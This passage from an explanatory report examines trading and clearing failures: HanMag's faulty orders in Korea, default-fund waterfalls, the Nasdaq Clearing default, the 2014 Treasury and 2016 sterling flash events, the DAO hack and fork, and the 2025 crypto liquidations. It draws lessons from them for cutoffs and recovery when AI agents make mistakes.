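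Another safeguard operates at the exchange and doesn't depend on the broker. In January 2014 Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) announced that the exchange would accept futures and options orders only within a certain range of the latest price (FSC, *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions*, 2014). The range is between 1% and 5%, according to NYIF. HanMag's order to sell at 0.51 was 98% below the going price and its order to buy at 62.65 was 81% above, so the exchange would have rejected both even with the widest range.

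But a band of this kind moves with the market. If each trade is 5% below the one before, about eighty trades can take a price from 32.5 to 0.51, and HanMag's program could make that many in a third of a second. Price bands therefore work best alongside a limit on the total.

### The trades stood

In 2010 the American share exchanges cancelled the worst trades within hours, under existing rules. The Korean rules gave HanMag much less recourse. The Korea Exchange (KRX) could correct a derivatives trade only if both parties agreed, according to the FSC. A KRX official told the *Financial Times*, in a report that Euro2day carried, that HanMag had applied to cancel only one order. That order had lost 550 million won, less than the exchange's 1 billion won minimum for a cancellation. The official did not know why HanMag had left out the rest, and HanMag declined to comment.

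HanMag also asked the exchange to hold back settlement. KRX refused and paid the counterparties the next day. Traders deal with strangers on an exchange because they expect the clearing house to pay even if something goes wrong at the other firm. Most of the firms that had profited later gave the money back voluntarily, according to The Asia Business Daily. Cassia kept its gain of about 36 billion won, more than three-quarters of HanMag's loss.

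HanMag sued Cassia for an initial 10 billion won. After HanMag went bankrupt, the Korea Deposit Insurance Corporation became its trustee and took over the case. Under Korean law, a party can cancel a contract it made by mistake unless it was grossly negligent. Even a grossly negligent party can cancel if the other side knew about the mistake and exploited it. The courts found HanMag grossly negligent because it had not checked its orders and had let an unlicensed vendor's employee enter figures that affected its prices.

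The remaining question was whether Cassia knew of the mistake. The trustee called about a hundred of Cassia's orders predatory because they were placed at prices where a trade made no sense. But Cassia had entered many of its orders before the market opened, and it had quoted in the same way on the days before and after. It also appeared to be using similar software, so it may be that no person saw HanMag's prices and decided to exploit them. The Supreme Court of Korea held that a strange price does not by itself prove that the other side knew of a mistake, and in April 2023 it upheld the judgment for Cassia.

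By then the case had lasted more than nine years, although nobody disputed who had sent which order. A good audit trail showed that Cassia's orders often came first, but that was not enough to recover the money. The FSC's 2014 plan was meant to spare later victims a similar case. It gave KRX direct authority to cancel trades that threaten settlement and introduced a punitive fee for whoever placed the faulty orders.

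### Who pays, and in what order

When a member defaults, a clearing house covers the losses from several funds in a fixed order, called a waterfall. It first uses the defaulter's own margin and contribution to the default fund. The next source can be either the clearing house's own capital or the surviving members' contributions.

Suppose a member fails with losses of $80 million. It has posted $40 million of margin and paid $5 million into the default fund. The clearing house has set aside $10 million of its own capital, and the surviving members have paid $100 million into the fund.

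| Source of money | Clearing house's capital comes before members' money | Clearing house's capital comes after members' money |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulter's margin | $40 million | $40 million |
| Defaulter's contribution to the fund | $5 million | $5 million |
| Clearing house's capital | $10 million | $0 |
| Surviving members' contributions | $25 million | $35 million |

Members usually share their part of the loss in proportion to what they paid into the fund. A firm that contributed 8% of the $100 million would lose $2 million under the first arrangement and $2.8 million under the second. It then has to top up the fund, even though it did nothing wrong and could not have seen the defaulter's books.

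In 2013 Korea used the second arrangement. The exchange's own money was at risk only after a members' fund of 200 billion won (about $190 million) had run out, according to Finadium's *The Korea Exchange*. HanMag's default was far too small to exhaust the fund, so the exchange paid nothing. Finadium puts the surviving members' loss at $45 million, of which four foreign firms (Newedge, Morgan Stanley, JP Morgan and Credit Suisse) bore about $10 million. *CCP failures* (2018), published by the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, gives a figure of more than $40 million.

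KRX successfully sued HanMag's estate for 41.1 billion won, the amount it had paid out beyond HanMag's own contribution to the fund. BizHankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds* reports that KRX had recovered 3.4 billion won, or about 8%, by the time the bankruptcy closed. Other creditors received nothing. The trustee had countersued for 6 billion won, alleging that the exchange had supervised the market negligently, but the courts dismissed the claim.

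The members were angry about incentives as well as money. A clearing house decides whom to admit and how much margin to demand, and if its own capital is used last, it loses little by being lax. *Korea trading error prompts global clearing house review* reports that the Futures Industry Association, a trade body, responded with plans to review the waterfall at every clearing house in the world. KRX has since changed its order so that part of the exchange's reserve is used before the surviving members' contributions and the rest after them, according to its *Sequence of Use of Settlement Resources*. If all of that runs out, the exchange can demand further payments from members, up to the amount of their original contributions, within two business days.

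The Asia Business Daily reported in 2022 that the members' fund had grown from 200 billion won in 2011 to about 2.36 trillion, and the exchange's reserve from 100 billion to 450 billion. The reserve therefore shrank from half the size of the members' fund to about a fifth. HanMag was still the only default in Korea that had required such payments.

### A default without a faulty order

Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden did use its own capital before its members' contributions, but it still passed a large loss to them in September 2018. Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader who was himself a member, had used futures to bet that German and Nordic electricity prices would converge. Weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy pushed them apart instead. On 10 September he failed to pay a margin call in full, and Nasdaq declared him in default the next morning.

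According to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), Nasdaq auctioned the defaulting trader's position among four other members, and the winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond the collateral he had posted. Nasdaq's own capital covered the first €7 million. The other €107 million took almost two-thirds of the members' €166 million fund. Nora Buli reported for Reuters that members had two business days to cover the loss or face default themselves.

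No program had malfunctioned, and Aas apparently meant every trade he made, so a pre-trade check for typing errors would have found nothing wrong. The error was in his margin. Nasdaq calculated it from the largest two-day price movements of the previous year, with an addition for the very largest, and then gave him a 50% discount because German and Nordic prices usually moved together. Such a discount is reasonable for many portfolios, since a gain on one half largely offsets a loss on the other. But Aas could lose only if the two prices moved apart, which Nasdaq treated as unlikely when it gave the discount. Nasdaq also charged him nothing extra for holding a large part of a shrinking market, where any buyer of his position would demand a low price.

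Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, later found that a calculation error had led Nasdaq to ask for too little margin, and that Nasdaq had required too little financial and operational capacity from its members (*Nasdaq Clearing receives warning and administrative fine of MSEK 300*, 2021). An appeal court reduced the fine from 300 million kronor to 250 million (Finansinspektionen, *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*). Aas meanwhile agreed to sell his assets, and Nasdaq promised in its *Update on Commodities Member Default* (2018) to give members a proportionate share of whatever it recovered.

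Size alone does not explain the loss. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, it had 66,390 interest-rate contracts at a London clearing house, with a face value of $9 trillion. Closing them used about a third of Lehman's margin and cost the other members nothing. According to BIS, the outcomes differed because Lehman's positions were fairly balanced and part of a much larger market.

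A default fund spreads a loss thinly enough for most firms to bear, but it also exposes every member to the losses of the worst-run one. AI agent owners with no common fund at least avoid that risk.

### Capital and a program that is still running

Capital can make an accident less likely because it gives a firm's owners something to lose. HanMag's weak capital may have had the opposite effect. According to PostTrade 360, Park said the firm's capital was already impaired and senior managers were encouraging traders to pursue profit at the expense of its risk policy. Economists would expect this of a nearly insolvent firm, because its owners keep the gains from a gamble while creditors bear much of the loss. But this is one executive's account, given twelve years later, and the executive's exchange had spent much of that time defending itself against a charge of negligence.

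The evidence from Nasdaq is less encouraging, because it set the margin too low even though its own capital was first in line after the defaulter's. Perhaps its €7 million was too little to make it careful when the members' fund held €166 million. Competition between clearing houses may be another reason, according to BIS, because lower margins attract traders.

Neither HanMag's equity nor the 200 billion won in the members' fund slowed the program, which kept sending orders throughout those 143 seconds. The fund had enough money to cover the loss the whole time. Capital can stop a program only if software checks the program's orders against it during trading. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers in the United States to do this by enforcing capital limits. The Korean guideline has a similar check for certain institutional clients, whose exposure may not exceed five times their deposits.

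HanMag could have tied its program to its capital in the same way. If its system had cut off trading once losses reached 10 billion won, half its equity, HanMag could have paid for the mistake itself. At an even rate of loss, the program would have stopped after about 31 seconds. AI agents would need a similar cutoff even if they carried the bonds or insurance that some people propose. A bond might compensate someone whose files an agent has deleted, but the agent would go on deleting files until a person or another program cut off its access.

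## Treasury bonds in 2014 and sterling in 2016: price shocks across several venues

In 2010 CME could halt the E-Mini's fall because the contract traded only on its computers. No company can halt all trading in US government bonds or currencies. Both trade on many venues, some with circuit breakers and some without, and dealers also trade privately with their clients. Each market has had a violent price shock that nobody could halt everywhere, and each time most of the move reversed within minutes.

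### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

A Treasury bond pays fixed interest, so when its price rises, its yield (the annual return to someone who buys at that price) falls. On the morning of 15 October 2014, weak retail sales figures had already pushed yields down. At 9:33 in New York the yield on the ten-year bond started to drop again, with no news to explain it. It fell from 2.02% to 1.86% in just over six minutes, then climbed back to 1.99% in the next five. The price therefore jumped and then fell most of the way back. A bond that cost $100 at the start would have been worth about $101.45 at the peak.

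That is small compared with the losses of May 2010, but Treasury prices seldom move so fast. The main account is the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), which Treasury staff wrote with the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. Over the whole day, the yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points. Since 1998, the range had been wider on only three days, all with major policy news.

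Dealers and fast trading firms traded the newest bonds mainly on two electronic platforms, BrokerTec and eSpeed. Futures on the bonds traded on the Chicago Board of Trade, part of the same group as CME. Programs that traded both the bonds and the futures kept their prices closely linked, with a lag of about five milliseconds.

BrokerTec and eSpeed had no circuit breakers. The futures exchange had them, but none halted Treasury futures that morning. Trading continued at six to ten times its usual volume, and the price rose and fell without large gaps between consecutive trades. The platforms cancelled no trades afterwards.

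Much of this continuity came from principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, almost entirely by program. They cut the size of their orders but kept their buying and selling prices close together. Banks moved their quotes further from the market price and for short periods offered almost no bonds for sale on the platforms. Between 9:30 and 9:45, standing orders were at about a fifth of their normal level. But some of the trading firms' programs also bought aggressively as the price rose, which pushed it higher.

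The price turned at about 9:39. Futures traders could see only the ten best prices on each side of the market, so as the price climbed, several large orders to sell 30-year bond futures, placed earlier at higher prices, came into view. Most of them never traded, because the price fell back before it reached them. The investigators noted only that the orders' appearance coincided with the turn in price. Still, the orders showed that someone was already willing to sell at those prices, and programs that measure the balance of buyers and sellers could have reacted at once.

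### What the investigators could and could not see

The staffs obtained orders and trades from BrokerTec, eSpeed and CME, with timings to the millisecond or better and identifiers for the firms involved. They also obtained data for sixteen other days for comparison. The identifiers showed, for instance, that some firms were trading with themselves, probably because one of a firm's programs was buying while another was selling. These trades made up 14.9% of ten-year bond trading while the price was rising, compared with 5.6% on the comparison days.

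The data did not include dealers' trades with their clients, or trades in swaps and options, whose prices also depend on interest rates. Some traders suspected that dealers had driven the price up further by buying bonds to hedge options, but the staffs had little data to check this. After nine months they had found no single cause. In 2010, by contrast, the CFTC had identified the large E-Mini seller within days. The agencies' plans included a standing agreement to share confidential data on bonds and futures.

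Many of the trades also lacked the protection that HanMag's counterparties had. By 2014, firms outside the clearing house for Treasury bonds were trading more on the platforms than its members were. These outside firms settled with one another directly or through a member bank. The U.S. Department of the Treasury warned that such trades might not carry the same margin or agreed rules for sharing losses as cleared trades. If one of those firms had failed that morning, a default fund might not have been available to absorb the loss.

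In December 2014 CME began limiting how far the prices of some interest-rate futures could move, but the limits did not apply to BrokerTec or eSpeed. Less than two years later, a similar limit on sterling futures was triggered while the rest of the currency market stayed open.

### Sterling after midnight

Currency trading is even more scattered, with about 60 or 70 platforms and no consolidated record of trades. CME's sterling futures and Thomson Reuters Matching, a platform where dealers trade with one another, each handled perhaps 5–10% of sterling trading. Thomson Reuters Matching and EBS, another large platform, ran some pre-trade checks but had no circuit breakers.

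Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9% against the dollar in under forty seconds. The times below come from *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report by the BIS Markets Committee, a group of central banks.

| London time | Pound on Thomson Reuters | Sterling futures at CME |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | $1.26 | Open |
| 00:07:15 | $1.24 | Ten-second pause after a sharp two-second move |
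| 00:07:29 | Below $1.24 and falling | Price reaches the daily floor of $1.2217, below which nobody may trade |
| 00:07:41 | $1.1491, the low | Floor in force |
| 00:08 to 00:09 | $1.20 to $1.22 | Floor in force |
| 00:09:29 | Still volatile | Two-minute halt, then a lower floor |
| About 00:20 | About 2.2% below the starting price | Settled at a similar level |

A second ten-second pause in the futures followed at 00:11:57. That day the pound closed in London 1.7% below its previous close.

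Nobody has established what started the selling. Sterling began to fall ten seconds before the *Financial Times* published the Brexit story that early commentary blamed. BIS gives more weight to automatic selling. Dealers with positions in options had to sell more sterling as it fell to keep their overall risk steady, and some clients had left stop-loss orders. Data from twelve banks suggest that these two sources could have required up to £3.5 billion of sales during the fall. Actual trading on Thomson Reuters and CME between 00:05 and 00:15 came to just over £2 billion.

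### A missing reference price

CME's pause covered at most about a tenth of normal sterling trading, but it may have disrupted much more trading than that, because some dealers use the futures price to set their own prices.

Suppose a dealer's program sees futures trading at $1.24 and offers to buy pounds at $1.2395. If futures trading then stops, the program has no current futures price to show whether the pound is still worth $1.24 or has fallen to $1.22. If it buys £5 million at $1.2395 and the price turns out to be $1.22, the dealer loses $97,500. The dealer also can no longer sell futures there to offset the risk of holding the pounds. The safe response is to quote a much worse price or none at all. Other dealers' programs rely on those quotes, so each withdrawal makes another more likely.

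Once the pound was trading at $1.20 on other platforms, few people would pay the futures floor of $1.2217, so sellers who could not wait had to use a venue that was still open. A halt at one venue can therefore push sales to others just as buyers there are withdrawing. This is an inference from the rules and prices, since nobody has counted the orders that moved, but BIS raises a similar concern about 24 August 2015, when halts covered only some parts of the American share market.

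Bank of England staff estimated in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) that the observed imbalance between buy and sell orders would normally move the price by between 1.03% and 2.87%, depending on the model's settings. The 1.8% fall in the first fifteen seconds is within this range, but the whole fall was several times larger. *The October 2016 sterling flash episode* (Noss, Pedace and colleagues, 2017), the earlier working paper on which the article draws, suggested that this excess might support the idea that the futures pause amplified the fall.

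That is weak evidence, because anything that made buyers withdraw would leave the same excess. Traders on duty at that hour often had less experience of sterling and lower risk limits, and some firms' programs automatically stopped quoting. The timing is also inconclusive. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices widened sharply just as the futures paused, but the plunge that triggered the pause would have frightened dealers anyway. Similarly, the E-Mini pause of 2010 came just before a rebound, but that timing doesn't show that the pause caused it.

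Treasury bonds had no halt and no large gaps in price, but this is weak evidence that no halt is better than a partial one, because the time of day could account for much of the difference in damage. The Treasury shock came at a busy time of the morning, while sterling's came when London and New York were both closed. BIS estimated that dealers' quotes in sterling were several times more sensitive to volatility at night than during the day, although the estimate is imprecise.

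### Trades with no agreed low

In 2010 the share exchanges agreed within hours on which trades to cancel. The currency market had no body that could decide this for everyone. The parties to some of the most extreme sterling trades cancelled them or revised the price, often by private agreement or under the terms of a particular contract, while other trades stood. Two people who had sold at the same bad price could therefore get different results, depending on whom they had dealt with.

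The market had no agreed lowest price. Thomson Reuters recorded $1.1491, while other platforms reported lower trades. This matters for derivatives that depend on whether a price has ever reached a certain level. Suppose a company holds an option that becomes worthless if the pound trades at $1.15 or below. The company loses the option if the Thomson Reuters low counts, but keeps it if both sides decide to disregard trades below $1.16.

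Traders told the central banks that they had not felt able to agree on a low price among themselves because they feared breaking competition or conduct rules. The group drafting a global code of conduct for currency trading then took up the question. Until then, nobody had clear standing to set a common rule for the currency market, a gap much like the one Reid and colleagues find among open agents.

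### Why the prices came back

*Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018) uses private trading data to show who bought while the pound was falling. The data come from records that firms must send to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and cover derivatives that parties trade directly with each other, mostly agreements to exchange pounds and dollars at a later date. Dealers' trading fell to less than 1% of its usual volume. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* reports a drop from about £32 million a second to £0.2 million.

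Dealers normally pass on the risk of a client's trade by trading with another dealer. Trades between dealers fell from 61% of all transactions to 2%, and dealers could effectively hedge only 31% of their client trades. Hedge funds, asset managers and other financial firms replaced them as buyers, though they offered sellers poor prices. These firms took part in 98% of trading by volume, compared with 35% in normal times.

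They had an obvious reason to. A firm that believes the pound is worth $1.24 and can buy it for $1.16 expects to make:

expected profit = number of pounds × (estimated value − price)

On £1 million the profit is 1,000,000 × (1.24 − 1.16) = $80,000. At a price of $1.23 it would be only $10,000, so the reward for correcting an error grows with the error. Each purchase also helps correct the error by using up some of the cheapest offers, which pushes the price back up. The buyer doesn't need to know why the price fell, have authority over any platform or coordinate with anyone. In the Treasury shock prices rose instead, so the profit went to whoever sold the overpriced bonds.

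For this to work, someone must have money to trade with and an idea of value that does not come from the latest price. A program that values the pound by its last trade cannot identify $1.16 as a bargain. A British exporter that pays wages in pounds can, and so can a fund that has compared Britain's interest rates and trade with those of other countries.

Automatic selling, by contrast, pushes the price down further, because a lower price triggers more of it. The pound may have stopped falling partly because this selling ran out. BIS found that the potential sales required by options and client orders levelled off near the lowest prices. An end to forced selling can stop a fall, but the price rises again when buyers are willing to pay more. In both markets, they did so without a halt across all venues.

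### When prices do not correct themselves

Other currencies have recovered in similar ways. In August 2015 the New Zealand dollar fell about 10% against the yen in two minutes and regained nearly all of it within 35 minutes. In January 2016 the South African rand lost about 8% in ten minutes and took four hours to recover three-quarters of the loss. BIS could not identify anything in particular that had steadied the market in either case. These cases can't show how often prices correct themselves, because people usually call a sudden fall a flash crash only if the price has recovered.

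A price shock is harder to correct when nobody knows what the price should be. In January 2015 the Swiss National Bank stopped limiting the franc's rise against the euro. The franc rose about 41% in twenty minutes, then lost more than 60% of that gain in the next twenty. Some rise made sense, but traders had no recent market price they could use to judge how much. The central bank steadied the market by offering to trade within a range of prices, which gave other firms the confidence to return. It didn't operate the trading platforms, but it had more money and authority than any ordinary trader.

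Buyers can also know the right price and be unable or unwilling to act on it. Einar Aas, the Norwegian electricity trader, ran out of money when prices moved against him. During the sterling crash, around midnight, some traders had low risk limits, and others worried about the conduct rules for trading so far from the previous price. Many institutions later told the central banks that they were content to have stayed out, even though they could have bought very cheaply.

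BIS warns that a flash event could fail to correct itself and leave a market at a price with no basis in economic conditions. This had not happened in any of its examples, but if traders began to treat the wrong price as information, the buyers who normally correct it might not step in.

Even if the price fully recovers, those who lost money trading at the bottom do not get it back. According to BSI Economics' *Analysis of the flash crash that hit the British pound*, the retailer Sports Direct lost £15 million in the crash, about 5% of its net profit. Such losses are permanent because they are the source of the profits made by the buyers who push the price back up.

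### Files, databases and emails

Some failures among AI agents would be pricing errors, which outsiders could profit from correcting. If thousands of shopping agents bid up the price of rented computers, for example, other companies would have a reason to offer theirs without an operator asking them to. This would not work for failures that don't produce a wrong price.

A leaked file may even create the opposite incentive. A stranger who holds a company's customer list gains by using or selling it, and the more valuable the list, the greater the gain. Every copy also makes the next one easier to get. The company can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it can't change its customers' medical histories.

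The owner of a deleted database may be willing to pay a lot to get it back, but money helps only if a copy exists. Like margin, a backup has to be in place before the accident. Shared software code is the closest parallel to sterling, because many developers keep complete copies on their own machines. If an agent wipes the main version, any of them can restore it, just as any fund with its own estimate of the pound's value can buy when the price is wrong. But the developers earn no trading profit from restoring it, and someone has to notice the loss and care enough to fix it.

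How easily an agent can correct a mistaken email depends largely on what the recipient has done. If the agent gives the wrong time for a meeting, a second message may be enough. If it accepts a contract by mistake, the other party may profit by enforcing it, as Cassia profited by keeping its gains from HanMag. If the recipient is another agent that has already ordered parts and emailed three suppliers, a correction sent only to that agent leaves the suppliers working from the original mistake.

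## The DAO in 2016 and the crypto liquidations of October 2025

Nobody could halt sterling trading everywhere in 2016, but each platform was run by a company that could shut it down. The DAO, an investment fund that ran as software on the Ethereum blockchain, had no such company. In June 2016 an attacker took almost a third of its money while anyone online could watch.

### A fund without a manager

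A public blockchain is a ledger of accounts and transfers, and many independent computers each keep an identical copy. On Ethereum in 2016, the owners of some of these computers, called miners, earned fees for adding new transactions to the ledger in blocks. The network ignores any block that breaks its rules, so nobody can alter an entry unless most of the others go along. A smart contract is a program stored on such a ledger. It can hold ether, Ethereum's currency, and pay it out when someone sends an instruction that meets the program's rules. Even its author can't change or stop it later unless they built in a way to do so.

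The DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation, was a smart contract that pooled investors' ether. It raised more than $150 million in May 2016, according to Fortune (2016). Investors could leave only by splitting their share off into a new fund with the same code, known as a child DAO, and going through several waiting periods. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, recalls that this convoluted exit was the first thing that worried him. Three weeks before the attack, Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell, and two colleagues published a call for a moratorium on The DAO.

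### How the ether left

Sirer compares the flaw to a cash machine that pays out before it updates the customer's balance. Suppose an investor is entitled to 100 ether and asks to split. The contract checks her balance, moves 100 ether to her child DAO, and only then sets her balance to zero. But the attacker's account was a program, and the contract contacted it partway through the split. The program then requested another split. The contract checked the balance, which had not yet changed, and paid again. With a balance of 100 ether, twenty nested requests would collect 2,000 ether in a single transaction.

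People noticed the drain on 17 June while it was still happening. According to SiliconANGLE (2016), some tried to slow the attacker by flooding the network with other transactions. Exchanges that traded ether stopped withdrawals, Finextra reported, and ether's price fell from $21 to $15 within hours. The exchanges ran their own platforms but had no access to The DAO.

The drain ended because the attacker stopped, after taking about 3.6 million ether, then worth between $50 million and $60 million. Griff Green, one of a group of friendly hackers who had tried to intervene, later said they "weren't very successful at stopping the bleeding" and never knew why it ended (Cryptonewz, 2020). The group then used the same flaw to move the remaining 70% of the ether into its own child DAO before anyone else could take it.

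The ledger held a complete record of all this, with the time, amount and accounts for every transfer. The SEC had spent months assembling comparable data on the share market of May 2010. But the ledger identifies accounts, not their owners, so an investigator would need some other record to connect an account with a person. The day after the attack, someone claiming to be the attacker published a letter, quoted in Fortune, saying he had read the code carefully and had "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether". Investigators could check the number against the ledger, but they could not use it to identify who had written the letter.

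### Twenty-seven days

The attacker's ether was now in a child DAO, from which nobody could withdraw it for about 27 days. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's creator, pointed this out the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (Buterin, 2016). The waiting periods that Sirer had seen as a danger to investors were now keeping the attacker from taking the money. Similarly, the delay before settlement in 2010 had let stock exchanges cancel trades before anyone had to track down the shares.

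Buterin's post described a plan to freeze the money through a soft fork, a tightening of the rules that older software can still follow. Miners would install software that rejected any transaction reducing the balance of The DAO or its child DAOs. Buterin could not force them to install it.

On 28 June, two days before the freeze was due to begin, the research blog Hacking Distributed (2016) explained how attackers could exploit it. Ethereum charges a fee for each step of computation, which stops people from swamping the network. Under the freeze, a miner would have to run a program to find out whether it touched the frozen money. If it did, the miner would have to discard the transaction and collect no fee. An attacker could therefore spend almost nothing to send programs that ran a million steps of heavy computation and touched The DAO only at the end. Miners enforcing the freeze might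 then produce mostly empty blocks. The Ethereum Foundation, which funds development of the network, also issued a warning that day in *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016), and developers abandoned the freeze.

Checking transactions in advance would not have helped. As Hacking Distributed noted, no general method can predict what every Ethereum program will do without running it. Software that screens code from AI agents would face the same limit, which does not apply to pre-trade checks on orders.

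### The fork of July 2016

The remaining option was a hard fork. This is a rule change that older software rejects, so anyone who does not upgrade ends up on a separate ledger. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, set out the plan for the Foundation. Developers would list accounts, including The DAO and its child DAOs. At block 1,920,000, all the ether in those accounts would move to a recovery contract, from which investors could reclaim one ether for every 100 of their DAO tokens.

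The fork left the transaction history alone and made one new transfer that the old rules would not have allowed. Fortune (2016) called this a full rollback of the malicious transactions, but Blockworks' *The Ethereum ‘rollback’ idea was a joke* explains that it was narrower than a rollback, which would have undone every payment made since the attack.

The hard fork took place on 20 July and moved about 12 million ether. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that roughly 85% of miners were working on the new version and that the recovery contract had already paid out about 4.5 million ether.

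Wilcke had written that no single entity, including the Foundation, could make the decision. But the Foundation's software, Geth, needed a default setting, which would apply to the many users who never change it. The Foundation left that choice to the carbonvote, an online poll that weighted votes by holdings of ether. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported 87% support for the fork at last count. Users who disagreed could switch the fork off.

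Around 20% of the network, according to Blockworks, carried on with the old ledger under the name Ethereum Classic. In their declaration of independence, its supporters objected that the carbonvote was unrepresentative, and that the vote's organisers had called it unofficial until the day before the decision to fork. Their deeper objection was to the precedent. The Foundation had advertised applications that would run without third-party interference, yet a majority had now taken ether from an account because it disapproved of how the owner got it. If that was possible, they argued, one person's ether was no longer as good as another's. They also complained that developers had left both ledgers able to accept the same signed transactions, so a payment on one could be copied to the other, and exchanges and users lost some of their tokens.

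The fork could not reverse anything on the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had a claim to the ether. That claim mattered less as people left the ledger. Sirer puts Ethereum Classic's value today at far less than 1% of Ethereum's.

### What the reversal depended on

The delay was essential because it kept the ether in a few known accounts, which developers could list. If the attacker had been able to sell it to thousands of buyers, recovering it would have meant taking it from innocent people and perhaps undoing their later trades too. The thieves who took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 faced no such delay. Tim Beiko, an Ethereum developer, called a rollback "technically intractable", Sherwood News reported.

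But having enough time to act was evidently not sufficient by itself. In 2017 a fault in Parity, a program for storing ether, permanently locked up $180 million. There was no hurry, because nobody could move the money, and the victims included one of Ethereum's co-founders. Blockworks notes that the network still did not intervene, nor did it after larger thefts in 2022 and 2023.

The DAO may have been different partly because so much ether was at stake. By Sirer's figures, the attacker held 5% of all ether and another 10% was still at risk, so the theft threatened people who had never invested in the fund. Hacking Distributed also estimated that without a fork, investors would lose between 30% and all of their money, since the friendly hackers' child DAO was not yet safe from attack.

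The Foundation wrote the main program, chose how to set the default and, in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016), committed its resources to the new ledger after the network split. It does not meet this report's definition of an operator, because it could not compel anyone to run its software. Todd, in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, complained at the time of pressure from Ethereum's developers to rescue a fund that was not part of Ethereum. The reversal took 33 days and needed a group with the Foundation's influence. Agents' owners have no equivalent body, and few of their accidents would stay unchanged for a month.

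### Forced sales in October 2025

By 2025 a large part of crypto trading took place on exchanges with operators. On Friday 10 October, President Trump announced a further 100% tariff on China, and bitcoin fell by more than 12%, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tariffs Upend Crypto Market, Trigger Record Liquidations* (2025). By late that night exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions belonging to over 1.6 million traders, including more than $7 billion in one hour, according to CoinGlass data cited in PYMNTS's *Tariff Threat Triggers Record $19 Billion in Crypto Liquidations*. These figures measure the size of the positions, and the traders' own losses were smaller.

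Most of these positions were perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. A trader puts up collateral worth a fraction of the position. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who posts $1,000 to bet $10,000 on a rising price. A 10% fall wipes out her collateral. To avoid having to cover losses beyond that, the exchange sells her position once the price has dropped 9%, a step called liquidation. But if the price falls so fast that the position sells at 12% below her starting price, the loss is $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short.

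Each forced sale also lowers the price a little, which may bring the next trader to her limit. Stop-loss orders in the E-Mini created the same feedback, except that here the exchange places the orders. The selling can spread from one coin to another because many traders use a single pool of collateral for all their positions. CoinGecko describes how a loss on one coin left traders with too little collateral to support their other positions.

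### Taking from the winners

Crypto exchanges keep insurance funds for shortfalls like that $200. When a fund runs out, most of them turn to auto-deleveraging, in which software closes the positions of traders who are winning. Suppose the trader above had bought 100 coins at $100, so that her collateral runs out at $90, and the market is now at $88. Another trader has sold 100 coins short at $100 and is $1,200 ahead. The exchange closes both positions against each other at $90, so his profit is $1,000. His contribution is:

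profit given up = number of coins × (price at which the loser's collateral runs out − market price)

Here that is 100 × (90 − 88) = $200, which equals the shortfall. He keeps his deposit and the rest of his gain, but his position is closed without his consent.

A clearing house would have treated him differently. When HanMag failed, Korea's clearing house paid Cassia in full and charged the loss to the surviving members through the default fund. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) explains that crypto exchanges settle the loss at once because their customers are often pseudonymous and can withdraw quickly. If an exchange took weeks to decide who would pay, many would take their money out first.

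Most exchanges choose whose positions to close by multiplying each trader's profit by his leverage and starting with the highest result. On Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain, the software closed $2.1 billion of positions this way between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC on 10 October. Chitra estimates that it took $45 million to $51.7 million more profit from winning traders than was needed to cover the shortfall. When he and his colleagues replayed the event with a better algorithm, the excess fell to about $3 million. Chitra works for Gauntlet, a firm that models risk for crypto projects, and a replay cannot show how traders would have behaved under another rule. But outsiders can check his calculations because Hyperliquid's record is public. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) uses much the same data and puts the total value of closed positions at $2.05 billion.

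Binance, the largest crypto exchange, has stopped publishing files of individual liquidations, so *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) had to infer forced sales there from the number of open positions and the direction of trading. Binance has an operator, which The DAO did not, but it lacks a complete public record like The DAO's. Hyperliquid has much of both, because anyone can inspect its ledger or withdraw funds, while a small group controls which coins it lists and how it handles losses.

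### Who paid, and what one exchange could not reach

The best-documented compensation came from Binance. Three tokens that customers used as collateral, including one meant to be worth a dollar, had fallen far below their usual value on its platform. Binance paid affected users about $283 million (The Block, *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses*, 2025). Two days later it offered another $300 million to people whose positions it had liquidated, and $100 million in cheap loans to institutions (Bloomberg, *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff*, 2025). Binance decided whom to pay and how much after the event, whereas members of a default fund know its size and order of payment beforehand.

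Binance denies that these tokens caused the crash. Its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* puts the market's low at 21:20 to 21:21 UTC and the tokens' steep fall after 21:36. If those times are right, the tokens cannot have started the crash. In a later review, summarised by Cryptonewz (2026), Binance said that about 75% of liquidations came before the errors in its price index. Binance is the only source for that figure, and the errors may still have contributed to the remaining quarter. The head of OKX, a rival exchange, blamed the crash on "irresponsible marketing campaigns" by companies he did not name.

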